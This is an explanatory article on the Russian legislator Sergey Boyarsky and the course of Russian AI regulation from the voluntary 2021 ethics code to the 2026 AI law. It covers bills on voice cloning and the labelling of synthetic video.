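# Sergey Boyarsky on Russian AI legislation in the State Duma

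## Boyarsky, his committee and Russian AI rules up to 2024

Sergey Mikhailovich Boyarsky, born in Leningrad in 1980, is a deputy of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, and a member of United Russia, the governing party. Since 17 December 2024 he has chaired the Duma Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications (the Information Policy Committee). The committee's work included artificial intelligence until September 2026, when a newly elected Duma gave the subject to a separate committee.

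When Boyarsky became chair, Russia had no general law on AI. A few statutes touched on AI, and companies and institutions could sign a voluntary ethics code from 2021. Boyarsky's predecessor, Alexander Khinshtein, had already called for a separate AI law. Much of Boyarsky's record on AI concerns how far and how soon Russia should go beyond the voluntary code.

### From St Petersburg television to the committee chair

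Boyarsky ran for the St Petersburg legislature in 2011, became an adviser to the city's governor, Georgy Poltavchenko, in April 2012, and headed the television channel Saint Petersburg from 2012 to 2016. He won a seat in the Duma in September 2016 and was re-elected in 2021 and 2026. He has led United Russia's St Petersburg branch since December 2021. *Theft, mistresses, and U.S. passports*, a hostile investigation of the committee's members by The Insider, credits his political career to the connections of his father, the actor Mikhail Boyarsky. The evidence it offers, that the family lived in the same building as the city's mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, in the 1990s, is slight.

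His most visible early bill was an amendment to the law on mass media, which he wrote in May 2021 with a party colleague, Yevgeny Revenko. It makes an outlet liable for material it quotes from another outlet if nobody can identify the second outlet's chief editor and hold that person liable. The Duma adopted it without debate. Britain and the United States sanctioned him in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

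The committee chair became vacant in early December 2024, when Vladimir Putin made Khinshtein acting governor of the Kursk region, citing a need for "crisis management" there (The New Times, *Vladimir Putin appointed State Duma deputy Alexander Khinshtein as acting governor*, 2024). Boyarsky took over within two weeks. According to The Insider, his first deputy on the committee was Anton Gorelkin. Gorelkin has made his own statements on AI, which do not always reflect Boyarsky's views.

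After the September 2026 election, United Russia again nominated Boyarsky to chair the information policy committee. Dmitry Medvedev, the party's chairman, read out his name at a meeting of its governing bodies on 24 September, according to RIA Novosti's *ЕР предложила Боярского на пост главы комитета по информполитике* (2026). By late October, his page on the Duma's website, *Сергей Боярский* (State Duma, 2026), again listed him as chair and recorded that he held his seat through United Russia's federal list, not a single district.

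### What the committee and its chair can decide

The committee dates from 2012. Before then, the Duma's Culture Committee handled media questions, according to *New State Duma Committee to Oversee Mass Media* in The Moscow Times. The first chair, Alexei Mitrofanov, belonged to A Just Russia, but the decision to appoint him lay with another party, United Russia. Its presidium considered his candidacy first, and a meeting of its deputies then approved him two days before the committee was due to be created. TASS called the outcome "predictable".

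The whole State Duma formally appoints committee chairs by resolution and can remove them the same way, so a chair who fell out with the majority party could expect to lose the post. In July 2024 deputies voted to dismiss Pavel Zavalny, who had chaired the energy committee since 2015, and made him its first deputy chairman. In September they replaced him with a former energy minister. Interfax reported both changes in *Former Energy Minister Shulginov appointed head of State Duma energy committee* (2024).

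In October 2026, after AI had moved elsewhere, Boyarsky said his committee's field included communications, telecoms, the media, the protection of personal data "and much else". Olga Kondratyeva (2026) reported the interview in *В Госдуме сообщили о разделе сфер работы информационного и цифрового комитетов*. Besides bills, the committee can submit draft resolutions. In a State Duma letter of 2023, for example, it submitted one for the house to adopt on a report by the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, about the progress of digital transformation.

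Article 104 of the Russian constitution gives the right to introduce bills to the president, the government, the Federation Council (the upper house), its individual members, Duma deputies and regional legislatures. The two highest courts can also introduce bills on matters within their competence. A company or trade association has to persuade one of these to sponsor its text. Individual ministries don't have the right either. The Ministry of Digital Development, for instance, can draft a bill and publish it for comment, but the government as a whole submits it to the Duma.

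Once a bill arrives, the Duma's leadership assigns it to a lead committee, which examines the text and recommends whether the house should pass it. The house then normally votes three times:

- At the first reading deputies debate the general idea. The sponsor presents the bill and a member of the lead committee gives the committee's view.
- Before the second reading the lead committee collects amendments and sorts them into those it recommends and those it wants rejected. Deputies vote on these lists largely as blocks, though a deputy can ask for a separate vote on one item. Most of the detailed wording takes its final shape here.
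- At the third reading the house votes on the finished text as a whole, with no new amendments of substance.

An ordinary federal law needs 226 of the 450 votes. It then goes to the Federation Council and to the president for signature.

A chair therefore has influence over timing and wording, but little over whether a government bill passes. He leads the committee's meetings, can press for a bill to move quickly or slowly, and usually speaks for the committee in public. But the committee decides by vote, and the Duma can ignore its advice. The main choices in a government bill are made before it reaches the Duma, while ministries negotiate over the draft. Up to the first reading, the sponsor can withdraw the text or alter it at the lead committee's suggestion. After that, a chair's best chance to shape the bill comes when the committee sorts amendments. So when a chair tells reporters what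 a future AI law ought to contain, he is giving his opinion and perhaps bargaining, and his remarks are only weak evidence of what the government will write.

### The law on AI in 2024

On 11 April 2024, Khinshtein told journalists before a committee meeting that AI appeared in "only two laws in the form of referencing norms" (Interfax, *AI law necessary in Russia*, 2024). A referencing norm mentions a subject and refers to rules elsewhere, but creates few or no duties itself.

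He did not name the two laws, and the count looks a little low on substance. Two federal laws of 2020 had dealt with AI fairly directly. Law 123-FZ opened a five-year experiment in Moscow for companies developing AI, and it defines AI roughly as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and achieves results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Law 258-FZ lets the authorities temporarily relax particular rules for approved participants so that they can try out new digital technology. Still, Khinshtein's broader point holds, because both laws allowed experiments but neither put general obligations on those who build, sell or use AI systems.

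Khinshtein wanted a separate law to fill that gap. He argued that since Russia regulated the internet, it should also give AI "a certain legal framework". He welcomed the ethical declarations that businesses had accepted but thought them insufficient. In his view, AI had to exist within set boundaries and under human control, but lawmakers had to take care "not to harm and not to arrest technical progress".

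He argued for having a law but said almost nothing about its contents, naming no duties, penalties or supervising authority. The subject was to come up during work on a Digital Code, a planned codification of digital law involving the Digital Ministry, and no one had begun drafting the AI provisions. Khinshtein left for Kursk eight months later. The ministry published its first draft of an AI law only in March 2026, well into Boyarsky's time as chair.

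In May 2024 a Federation Council commission also held a round table on the abuse of AI, where senators warned about financial fraud and neural networks developed by Russia's enemies. Valery Zorkin, who chairs the Constitutional Court, rejected the idea of treating AI as a holder of rights as humans are, but accepted that robots need their own legal regime.

Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024), a Moscow daily, recounted both episodes in a front-page editorial that August, days after the European Union's AI Act came into force. It objected that Russia had begun to check "all the ethical boxes" in an industry still at the start-up stage, and warned that regulating something still "quite amorphous" too early could leave the country behind. The editorial drew a comparison with the Soviet campaigns of the late 1940s against genetics and cybernetics. It also quoted Sergei Markov, a developer of the GigaChat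 chatbot, who thought restrictions on AI could prove riskier than a dangerous superintelligence. Markov has an interest in the question, since GigaChat is a product of Sber, Russia's largest bank. The Soviet comparison also fits a ban far better than it fits the rules Russia had in 2024, which were voluntary.

### The AI Ethics Code of 2021

Those rules were in the AI Ethics Code (*Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*). The AI Alliance, an association founded by large Russian companies including Sber and Yandex, presents itself as the Code's developer in its *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition*. According to HSE University, a leading Moscow university, its experts took part in the drafting. The university's rector, Nikita Anisimov, signed the Code alongside the heads of other universities and technology companies at a 2021 forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: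 the Beginning of Trust".

The Code covers only civilian AI, and only ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not yet settle, so each new AI law narrows its scope. It defines "AI actors" broadly, to include developers, manufacturers, customers, data suppliers, operators, outside evaluators and people who draft AI regulations and standards. Foreigners are included if they work on a system in Russia or serve people there. Actors take on the Code's recommendations only by choosing to join it.

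Some provisions are phrased as duties and others as recommendations, and the difference matters for what a signatory has promised. Four of them give a fair idea of the whole:

- **Responsibility.** Signatories must not leave moral choices to an AI system or shift the blame for its decisions onto it. A person or a legal entity always answers for the consequences. A bank that refused a loan on a model's advice could not, on this principle, plead that the model had decided.
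- **Discrimination.** Signatories must take steps to make sure that their algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination against people or groups. The word "intentional" narrows the duty a good deal, because bias in AI systems often arises without anyone wanting it. A softer recommendation covers methods for detecting discrimination by race, sex, political views, religion, age and other traits. Openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently do not count as discrimination.
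- **Disclosure.** Signatories should tell users that they are dealing with an AI system where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, and let them break off the exchange. This is a recommendation.
- **Human oversight.** Signatories should keep people in a position to supervise a system, for example by logging its operation, and to cancel its socially or legally significant decisions where that is reasonably feasible.

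The disclosure principle applies only to conversations with a machine. The Code has no provisions on deepfakes, cloned voices or the marking of synthetic images, sound or video, though it does allow developers to label systems that have passed voluntary certification. On "strong", or general-purpose, AI, it goes further than might be expected of an industry document. Under the Code, signatories should cooperate in identifying attempts to create such AI, and the state should control its use.

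New signatories join by applying to the commission set up to implement the Code, which considers applications and keeps a public register of signatories. Each new signatory names an ethics officer, if possible on joining or within two months, who is responsible for carrying out the Code and serves as the contact on ethical questions. It may also create an internal ethics commission for disputed cases. The central commission, which oversees the Code, can form working groups with members from business, science and government. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes the Code and whose founders have signed it, runs the central commission's secretariat.

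The AI Alliance's most recent list of signatories, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* (2025), dates from October 2025 and is numbered up to 453. Some numbers and some organisations appear twice, so the true total is probably a little lower. The list includes Sber, Yandex, VK, Gazprom, Rosatom, Russian Railways, dozens of universities, the Volgograd puppet theatre and a company whose name transliterates as "AI Deepfake". *Иностранные подписанты* (2025), the AI Alliance's April 2025 list of foreign signatories, is numbered up to 51 and includes firms in Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya. The AI Alliance also announced that 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at the Global Digital Forum in 2025. These figures don't show whether signatories have changed anything in their products.

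The Code also has no fines for signatories who break it, no complaints procedure and no provision for removing anyone from the register. If the conduct also breaks Russian law, the ordinary penalties apply, as they would to a non-signatory. The Code does contain an incentive, since the authorities may consider membership when they give out support, and losing that goodwill could hurt a company that depends on state money. Signatories may, but need not, compile a public collection of the best and worst practices in the field. Being listed among the worst is the closest the Code comes to a punishment.

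The government has nevertheless continued to cite the Code. In September 2026, two months after the Duma passed an AI law, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko quoted the Code's principle of human responsibility at a youth festival, as reported in RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

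## The voluntary ethics code and the case against an early AI law, 2024–2025

In February 2025, about ten weeks after Boyarsky became chair, the government ruled out regulating AI for the next two years. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko explained why, and lawyers and technology companies made similar arguments for relying on voluntary standards in the meantime.

It is unclear whether Boyarsky wanted a general AI law in 2024–2025 or thought the AI Ethics Code was enough for the time being. Two of his reported statements from 2025 are relevant, one in July about labelling and one in December about AI as a military technology, but neither report has him mentioning such a law or the Code. The case for waiting came from the government.

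### The government's reasons for waiting

According to www1.ru's *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* (2025), Grigorenko argued that this was not the time to start regulating how companies develop and use AI. He said that premature restrictions could slow the technology down and that Russia could learn by watching what other countries did. The government also said it wanted to act neither too early nor too late, though the article mentions no test for recognising the right moment.

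An older objection concerns a law's form more than its timing. Russia's national AI strategy dates from a presidential decree of October 2019. According to Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, the strategy favours a decentralised system of rules because no single framework law could currently cover so many AI technologies, and imposing one would hold back development. Driverless lorries and chatbots do pose different problems, and waiting two years will not change that. Buryaga and colleagues, who work at HSE University, want binding rules to develop gradually, so they oppose a rigid early law but accept that some legislation will come.

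The fear of slowing developers had some basis in Russia's position. The consultancy Kesarev, in *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), describes the state's AI programme to 2030 as based on "catch-up development". The programme has to make up for sanctions, export restrictions and a sharp fall in venture investment since February 2022. A country in that position has less room for serious regulatory mistakes than one whose companies lead the market.

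Lawyers and companies added their support. *Development of AI regulations in Russia* (2025), an April summary by the law firm SEAMLESS Legal, cites unnamed experts who saw no immediate need for comprehensive regulation and thought better ethical and technical standards would be enough. Yandex, which would have had to bear the costs of a stricter law, wanted rules that respond to real risks rather than phobias.

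Even without a dedicated AI law, some legal duties already applied to AI or had been proposed. In December 2024 the government sent the Duma a proposal to make developers insure their liability for harm, according to www1.ru. Since 2023 the federal law on information has set conditions for collecting data to analyse internet users' preferences. As Buryaga and colleagues point out, companies can use AI for that analysis, so the provision affects AI without naming it.

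The experimental regimes that Law 258-FZ allows could in principle supply the experience that Grigorenko wanted before legislating. But 13 of the 16 regimes under way when Buryaga and colleagues wrote concerned unmanned vehicles, and legislators can learn very little about chatbots or synthetic video from such trials.

In May 2025 the government made a similar argument against a much narrower measure. Some deputies had proposed making the use of AI in a crime an aggravating circumstance, which would allow heavier sentences. In a draft reply, the government called this "premature", according to www1.ru (2025). It argued that AI needed a systematic approach and that changes to individual points could create legal uncertainty.

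Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together they leave lawmakers little to do. The February objection was that it was too early for systematic regulation, and the May objection was that a single amendment was unwelcome because regulation should be systematic. The pause was meant to last two years, but the Digital Ministry published its draft AI law about a year after Grigorenko spoke.

### Boyarsky's call for a binding rule

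Boyarsky's July statement points away from relying on volunteers. www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025), published on 26 July and based on a report by the news agency RIA Novosti, has him arguing roughly as follows:

1. Many media outlets already use AI to create and process material automatically.
2. This can mislead people, who do not always understand whether the author is a human or an algorithm.
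3. At a minimum, "a person has the right to know who wrote the text".
4. Russia should therefore introduce "some mandatory labeling of texts, articles, and images".

He offered this as an opinion, and his committee was to discuss it. His conclusion also assumes, though he did not say so, that outlets would label too little of their material if labeling were voluntary. This is plausible, because an outlet that admits to using AI may lose readers to a competitor that uses just as much without disclosing it. Each outlet therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A legal duty removes that problem, at least among outlets that obey the law.

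Boyarsky evidently did not think the Code's voluntary recommendation on disclosure was enough. It does not cover someone who only reads a machine-written article. His proposal for mandatory labels is much weaker evidence of what he thought about the rest of the Code. He could still have thought that the Code dealt well enough with discrimination or human oversight, and he could have wanted labels precisely because a general law was far off.

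In April 2025 Andrey Svintsov, deputy chairman of Boyarsky's committee, suggested that Russia begin regulating AI with mandatory labelling and called control over AI content "inevitable", according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). Boyarsky's July proposal is compatible with beginning with labelling. But Svintsov was commenting on a draft general law, and the July report does not show that Boyarsky supported that draft.

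Boyarsky's two statements, as reported, also omit the usual reasons for waiting: that rules would soon be out of date, that they would burden Russian developers, or that signatories of the Code could regulate themselves.

### What a voluntary code can reach

The Code is most useful with organisations that have signed it and have something to lose. A large bank that scores loan applicants with a model, for example, depends on the goodwill of the authorities. Its ethics officer can cite the Code when asking the bank to log the model's decisions or test it for bias before launch, without waiting for the Duma to pass a law. By April 2025 the signatories included 21 federal and regional agencies, according to Buryaga and colleagues, so the same pressure can work inside parts of the state.

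Soft rules are also easy to extend and revise. Russia has added voluntary declarations on responsible generative AI and on responsible exports of AI technology, as well as guidelines for general-purpose robots. If a principle works badly, its drafters can change it without taking a bill through three readings. This is an advantage in AI, where products may change faster than statutes.

A voluntary code does not bind those who never sign it, such as a fraudster who clones a voice to get money out of a pensioner. A general AI law might not deter him much either, because fraud is already a crime. But it could require the company that supplied the cloning tool to check its customers or mark its output, and make it pay if it did neither, whether or not it had signed the code. The number of signatories was also growing slowly by this time. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) gives an official count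 of 423 in September 2024, and the AI Alliance's list had 453 entries in October 2025.

Some of the Code's wording gives signatories a good deal of room to excuse themselves from a principle that proves more expensive than they expected. In August 2022, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog objected that the Code asks for human supervision only where this is "reasonably applicable" and questioned what the criteria were, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. A company that found supervision expensive could decide that it was not reasonably applicable. Statutes also use vague phrases, but courts eventually decide what they mean.

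The Code also does little for people harmed by an AI system. A rejected loan applicant can point out that the bank signed it, which may embarrass the bank, but she would need some other law to claim compensation.

### The drafts of 2025

Khinshtein had called for a binding law in 2024 but had not said what it should contain. The draft that deputies were discussing in April 2025, "On Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Russia", shows what such a law might have contained. According to www1.ru, it classified systems by risk and banned those whose risk was "unacceptable". It also required state certification and labels, and included rules on copyright and liability for harm to life, health or property.

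Several of these provisions directly address the Code's weaknesses. Liability would give an injured person someone to sue, and certification would apply even to companies that had declined to sign the Code. The report describes the draft as a way of carrying out the national AI strategy, but Buryaga and colleagues read the same strategy as warning against a framework law.

Experts quoted anonymously in the April report feared that hasty, strict rules would limit what companies and users could do and lead to technological regression. They had a point about certification, since a small firm might have to wait for approval each time it changed a model, while a bank the size of Sber could keep a department to handle approvals. The objection applies less to the liability rules, which place little burden on a careful developer until something goes wrong.

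By September 2025, a Duma working group preparing a bill had defined AI, www1.ru (2025) reported. The definition covers any data system, software or hardware that can process information in a way "reminiscent of intelligent behavior". The system must use machine learning or statistical methods to produce content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions that can affect the real or virtual environment.

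This definition is much broader than the one in the Moscow experiment law because it drops the comparison with human intellectual work. A shop's program that uses statistical methods to forecast next week's bread sales could arguably qualify. That breadth would hardly matter if the duties were light, but it would confirm much of what the critics feared if certification were compulsory.

Marina Dubrovskaya, a lawyer quoted in the same report, expected the lighter version, saying the bill would not be prohibitive and would concentrate on the security of personal data. So by the autumn of 2025 deputies were working on a general law, although the government had said there would be none in that period. These reports do not include Boyarsky's view of the working group's text, although AI was then part of his committee's field.

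### "Merely toys": the speech of 5 December 2025

Boyarsky made his broadest statement on AI in this period at a forum called Big Decisions of the Small Homeland. TASS's *AI is a military technology, not a toy* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI is "first and foremost, a military technology". He said that images, deepfakes and the other tools people encounter were "merely toys" compared with its military capabilities, where its real power lay. He called work on AI a matter of sovereignty and national security, and said that "the race for AI dominance must be won".

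In TASS's account of the speech, Boyarsky draws no conclusion about legislation, and his premises could support quite different laws. If Russia is in a race, there is a case for sparing its developers any duty that might delay them. That argument would fit light regulation and resembles Grigorenko's worry about slowing the technology. But Boyarsky's aim was more ambitious than the official programme, because he spoke of winning, while Kesarev describes a state planning to catch up.

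Yet governments rarely leave military technology to voluntary codes. They license its export, keep it secret and try to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A legislator who puts sovereignty first may therefore want strict rules on where data is kept and whose models the state can use, but ask little of domestic companies in their dealings with ordinary users. The 2026 AI law partly fits this pattern. According to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), it makes technological independence a principle and requires sovereign and national models to keep their servers and data in Russia, but leaves labelling optional.

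The speech does not support the view that the Code was sufficient. Boyarsky ranked military AI first, and the Code excludes military systems. Only five months earlier, he had also wanted mandatory labels on AI-made images, which he now counted among the "toys". These positions are consistent, because something less important than a weapon can still need a rule. But the word "merely" plays down the harm that a convincing fake can do to the person it shows, and it is hard to square with his argument in July that people have a right to know what they are looking at.

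### Volodin and the Chinese example

Three days later Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, addressed the parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a military alliance of Russia and several other former Soviet states. He said China had "done a lot" to regulate AI by law, and the assembly could ask Chinese colleagues how they had arrived at their solutions. Interfax's *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices* (2025) reports his view that China, unlike European countries, had protected its sovereignty and was shielding its citizens from "destructive content". He also said there was still no basic law on relations between humans and AI or robots.

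Volodin had been saying similar things since at least June 2024, when he told a CSTO meeting that civilian AI "should be regulated and controlled" and listed risks from cyber fraud to interference with national security, according to Interfax's *Russian State Duma speaker calls for regulating AI in civilian sector* (2024). That December the CSTO assembly adopted a resolution with recommendations on AI and robotics laws and sent it to the member states' parliaments to use in improving their legislation.

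In September 2025 a fault in the Duma's electronic system prompted him to say that "AI has no conscience" and that nobody should leave decisions requiring a conscience to neural networks. The Moscow Times' *Senior Russian Lawmaker Rejects Idea of AI Deputies* (2025) notes that he had long sought a legal framework for relations between robots and humans.

Boyarsky and Volodin both spoke of sovereignty that December. Boyarsky's speech concerned military strength and competition with other countries, while Volodin focused on AI's possible effects on people in Russia and asked that its opportunities be used in a way that would not harm "children, people and the state". Volodin's concern leads more directly to regulation, because children use the consumer products that Boyarsky had just called toys.

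Volodin also thought one foreign country had already produced something worth learning from, whereas Grigorenko in February had treated the need to watch other countries as a reason to hold off.

He did not say which Chinese rules he had in mind. China had no single general AI law, so it would have been an odd model for one. It had issued separate binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and public generative AI services, and since September 2025 it had required labels on AI-generated content. Of the proposals then circulating in Moscow, Boyarsky's mandatory labels were closer to that approach than the general draft from April.

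## Deepfakes, cloned voices and labels on AI content, 2024–2026

In July 2026, a year after Boyarsky called for mandatory labels, the Duma passed an AI law that lets users decide whether to label what they make. A month earlier, it had rejected a bill that would have required labels on synthetic video. Another bill, meant to protect people's voices from cloning, had been pending in the Duma since September 2024.

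Boyarsky's known role here is small. He argued for labels on AI content in July 2025, and that December he counted deepfakes among AI's "toys". He has no reported comment on voice cloning, the rejected bill or the proposals that followed the new law.

### The voice bill of September 2024

Russian law protects a person's face more clearly than their voice. Article 152.1 of the Civil Code requires a person's consent to publish and use their image, with a few exceptions. The Code has no matching article on voices, but Bill 718834-8 would add one, Article 152.3.

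According to www1.ru's *Protecting a person's voice from AI proposed in Russia*, the bill would require anyone using an AI-generated recording of a person's voice to get that person's consent. Recordings published in breach of this rule would have to be withdrawn from circulation. The bill has at least two exceptions, both similar to those for images. Consent would not be required if the use serves the state or the public interest, or if the person originally made the recording for a fee.

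Artem Sheikin, a senator who works on digital policy in the Federation Council, argued that existing law recognises no right to one's own voice, except when the voice is part of intellectual property such as a recorded song.

Some lawyers think existing law offers a little more than that. Budnik and Evpak (2024), in *Human Voice*, think a voice fits Article 150 of the Civil Code, which protects intangible goods that a person has from birth and cannot give away. But E. V. Khokhlova (2025) of the Second Cassation Court, in *Уголовно-правовые и цивилистические аспекты охраны голоса*, finds that the law does not settle the question for synthetic voices.

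### An actress's voice in an advertisement

Suppose an advertising agency clones an actress's voice from an audiobook she narrated and uses the clone in a radio advertisement praising a mattress, all without her permission.

Under existing law she could try several routes:

- **Her image.** Article 152.1 does not help, because a radio advertisement contains no picture of her.
- **Her performance.** If the agency had cut sentences out of the audiobook, she or the publisher would have a fairly strong claim. But the clone speaks new sentences, so the agency can reply that the advertisement contains none of her performance. She might still object to the copying of the audiobook to build the clone, if she could prove it.
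- **Her voice as an intangible good.** She can rely on Article 150, but she first has to persuade a judge that it covers voices, and synthetic ones too. The article then refers to other provisions for the form of protection, and none of them deals specifically with voices.

The bill would settle that the law protects her voice. She would have to show that the advertisement used it, and the agency would need her consent or an exception. The public-interest exception is unlikely to cover an advertisement for mattresses.

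The exception for paid recordings is more of a problem, because the publisher paid the actress to read the audiobook. If the exception covers any recording first made for money, the agency could argue that it never needed her consent. People who speak for a living would then get the least protection from the bill, although their recordings are plentiful and worth cloning. A court could read the exception more narrowly, so that a fee covers only the uses she was paid for. That seems closer to the bill's purpose, but she would have to persuade the court.

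Payment and consent also matter in real disputes. The prog.world article *How to protect your voice?* mentions Alena Andronova's case against Tinkoff Bank, which goes back to a 2019 agreement.

The actress would also have to prove that the voice is hers, but the bill does not define "voice", as Artjom Budnik (2025) points out in *Prosody in the Legal Protection of the Human Voice*. The drafters apparently relied on the word's everyday meaning. Budnik expects this to cause trouble in court, because experts comparing two recordings need to know which features count.

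Budnik and Evpak list strength, pitch and timbre as the main features of a voice and think experts can measure them well enough to tell whether two voices match. These features work less well for rappers, who are recognisable mostly by how they pronounce and time their words. Budnik and Evpak therefore propose protecting a broader "vocal identity" and using a neural network trained on artists' recordings to measure how closely a disputed sample matches.

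A narrow test may miss the copying if the agency shifts the clone's pitch slightly. But a test broad enough to catch it might also flag another actress who did the job honestly and happens to sound similar.

The bill was still a draft when Artjom Budnik analysed it in 2025, and its progress since then is unclear.

### Two bills on synthetic video

Bill 1069302-8, the labelling bill that reached the Duma in November 2025, covered only video, not the articles and images that Boyarsky had wanted labelled. A companion bill, 1069331-8, set the fines.

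The law firm KKMP set out the details in a note to clients. The main bill defined synthetic video as video that someone has wholly or partly created, altered or processed with AI so that it imitates real objects, people, events or actions. Each such video would need two labels:

1. A visible notice, "Created using artificial intelligence" or "Generated by AI", on screen for the whole of the playback.
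2. A machine-readable tag in the file's metadata, recording that AI was used, the date of the tag and the owner of the site. The tag had to survive copying and downloading, and nobody should be able to remove it without special tools.

The second label was more ambitious. A viewer can crop a notice out of a clip and repost it, but if the tag survived, the next site could recognise the clip automatically.

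The owners of sites and other online services, not the person who made the video, were responsible for labelling it. Fines ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for individuals, 100,000 to 200,000 for officials and 200,000 to 500,000 for companies.

This choice makes enforcement simpler, because a state can find a video platform more easily than it can find millions of uploaders. But the platform often doesn't know how a video was made. If a user uploads a fake clip of a mayor resigning and doesn't disclose its origin, the platform has to detect the fake itself or risk a fine. KKMP expected platform owners to need automatic detection systems, new upload procedures and an audit of videos already on their sites.

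The firm also found the definition unclear in borderline cases. Many video editors use AI to remove noise or correct colours, and the bill did not specify whether a holiday film edited this way would need a label. The bill clearly did not cover sound recordings, so a cloned voice in an audio message would have needed no label.

On 14 November the lead committee decided to send the main bill to the Duma's Council, which prepares the chamber's work. The bill on fines went back to its sponsors two weeks later because it lacked the government's written opinion. Without the bill on fines, the main bill would have created a duty with no fine of its own. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the bill on fines as under deliberation but does not record its return.

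### The vote of June 2026

The Duma rejected bill 1069302-8 on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The next day the advertising trade site Sostav, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that deputies had voted down a labelling bill by Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin.

Sostav and KKMP are almost certainly describing the same bill, although Sostav describes a label for any generated product, including images and texts, while KKMP reads the bill as covering only video. The dates fit, and Gusev's reported arguments in the Duma were about video. Sostav's report probably made the bill sound broader than it was.

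Gusev told the house that 70% of citizens could not distinguish a video made by a neural network from a real one, and that such material misled Russians every day. Under his proposal, anyone who posted an AI-made video on social media without saying so would be responsible for it. He argued that labels would be easy to check and would protect every citizen at no extra cost.

Even if the 70% figure is right, it shows only that people need help, not that labels would provide it. Checking is easy when a video has a label, but most harmful videos don't have one, and someone still has to establish that they are fake. The claim about cost is also hard to reconcile with the systems KKMP expected platforms to build. Gusev spoke as if the person posting the video would be liable, but the text KKMP analysed put the duty on the site's owner.

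Anton Gorelkin, Boyarsky's colleague on the committee, spoke against the bill. Sostav reports that he called it "hard to carry out" because its sponsors had not said at which stages the label should be applied or how anyone would be held responsible for its accuracy.

Both objections are reasonable. A clip may pass from the company that runs the generator to an editor, then to the person who posts it and to strangers who repost it. If a label is missing or wrong at the end, a court needs to know whose mistake it was. But both objections concern drafting, which the Duma can fix between the first and second readings if it likes a bill's basic idea. The majority also had little reason to save a competing bill, because the Digital Ministry's own draft AI law, published in March, already contained a provision on labelling audiovisual material.

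Sostav's account does not include the committee's formal recommendation or any comment from Boyarsky. Gorelkin's speech suggests that the committee was unfavourable to the bill, but it is not evidence of what Boyarsky, its chairman, thought. He had supported mandatory labels eleven months earlier, and he could still have held that view while thinking this bill badly drafted.

### The labelling rule in the 2026 AI law

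On 3 July the office of Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said that labelling AI-made photographs and videos would be voluntary for Russians. The radio station Govorit Moskva reported that the office expected demand for labels in the media, education and advertising, where they would keep users from being misled. This reason for using labels does not explain why they should be optional. According to the radio station Business FM, the final version of the bill had replaced a duty to label with an instruction to platforms to make labelling possible.

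The Duma adopted that version on 8 July as part of the 2026 AI law. RIA Novosti describes how the rule works:

- Anyone who uses a large foundation model (a large general-purpose model that can be put to many tasks) to make audio or visual material may attach a warning that AI was used.
- The user and the provider of the model settle the form and placing of the warning by agreement between themselves.
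- Owners of sites, apps and other services that carry information in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, and have more than 500,000 users a day, must make it technically possible for users to put the warning on their personal pages.

Only the last of these is a duty. It applies from 1 March 2027. The media specialist Ekaterina Dashevskaya told Izvestia that platforms do not have to look for AI content themselves. A large social network will therefore comply if it gives users a working option to mark a post, even if nobody uses the option or half the videos on its pages are unmarked fakes.

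The rule resolves Gorelkin's questions, but mainly by removing the labeling duty that raised them, so nobody needs to be held responsible for a missing label. It also spares platforms the cost of detecting AI content.

Leaving the form of labels to private agreement may make them harder to read. One service could use a small icon and another a line of text, and viewers would have to learn both. Bill 1069302-8 specified the label's wording and a machine-readable tag. However, a provider could presumably write a labelling requirement into its own terms of use, and Business FM's experts thought the measure might become a matter for self-regulation.

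Boyarsky got little of what he had asked for. The labels are optional, and the rule covers only audio and visual material, so it adds no requirement for news sites to tell readers when articles are machine-written.

### What labels can do against fraud

The labelling rule would have no effect on a phone call in which a fraudster clones a young woman's voice from clips she has posted and uses it to ask her father for money. The rule applies to personal pages on large platforms, not to phone calls, and a fraudster would not disclose that the voice is synthetic. If he posted a fake video on a social network instead, he could ignore the labelling option.

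The rule helps people who don't want to deceive anyone. A comedian can label a parody of a minister so that viewers don't take it for news, and a teacher can label a reconstructed historical scene. This prevents some honest confusion, which is useful but different from stopping crime. Business FM's experts also thought the measure alone would not solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud.

The voice bill would not stop telephone fraudsters either, because its consent rule is much less useful against an anonymous caller than against an advertising agency with an address and a bank account. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, reported that in September 2026 Sheikin attributed the growth of deepfake fraud largely to voice and image generation tools becoming cheaper and easier to use. A consent rule or an optional label does not make those tools harder to obtain.

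In July 2026, deputies from the nationalist LDPR and two senators introduced a bill that would make the use of generated audiovisual material in a crime an aggravating circumstance, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The government had called a similar idea "premature" in May 2025. Longer sentences may deter some offenders, but only if they expect to be caught, and the bill does nothing to make that more likely.

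### The August 2026 proposals

The voluntary rule was only weeks old when two groups proposed to make labelling compulsory.

The first proposal came from Communist faction deputies Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Korniyenko and Mikhail Matveyev, who introduced bill 1317978-8 on 17 August as an amendment to the 2026 AI law. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, anyone who gives people access to a large foundation model would have to label material created or altered with it. The government would decide the label's form, content and placing. RIA Novosti reports that the bill is meant to protect the public from disinformation and reduce crimes that such material makes possible.

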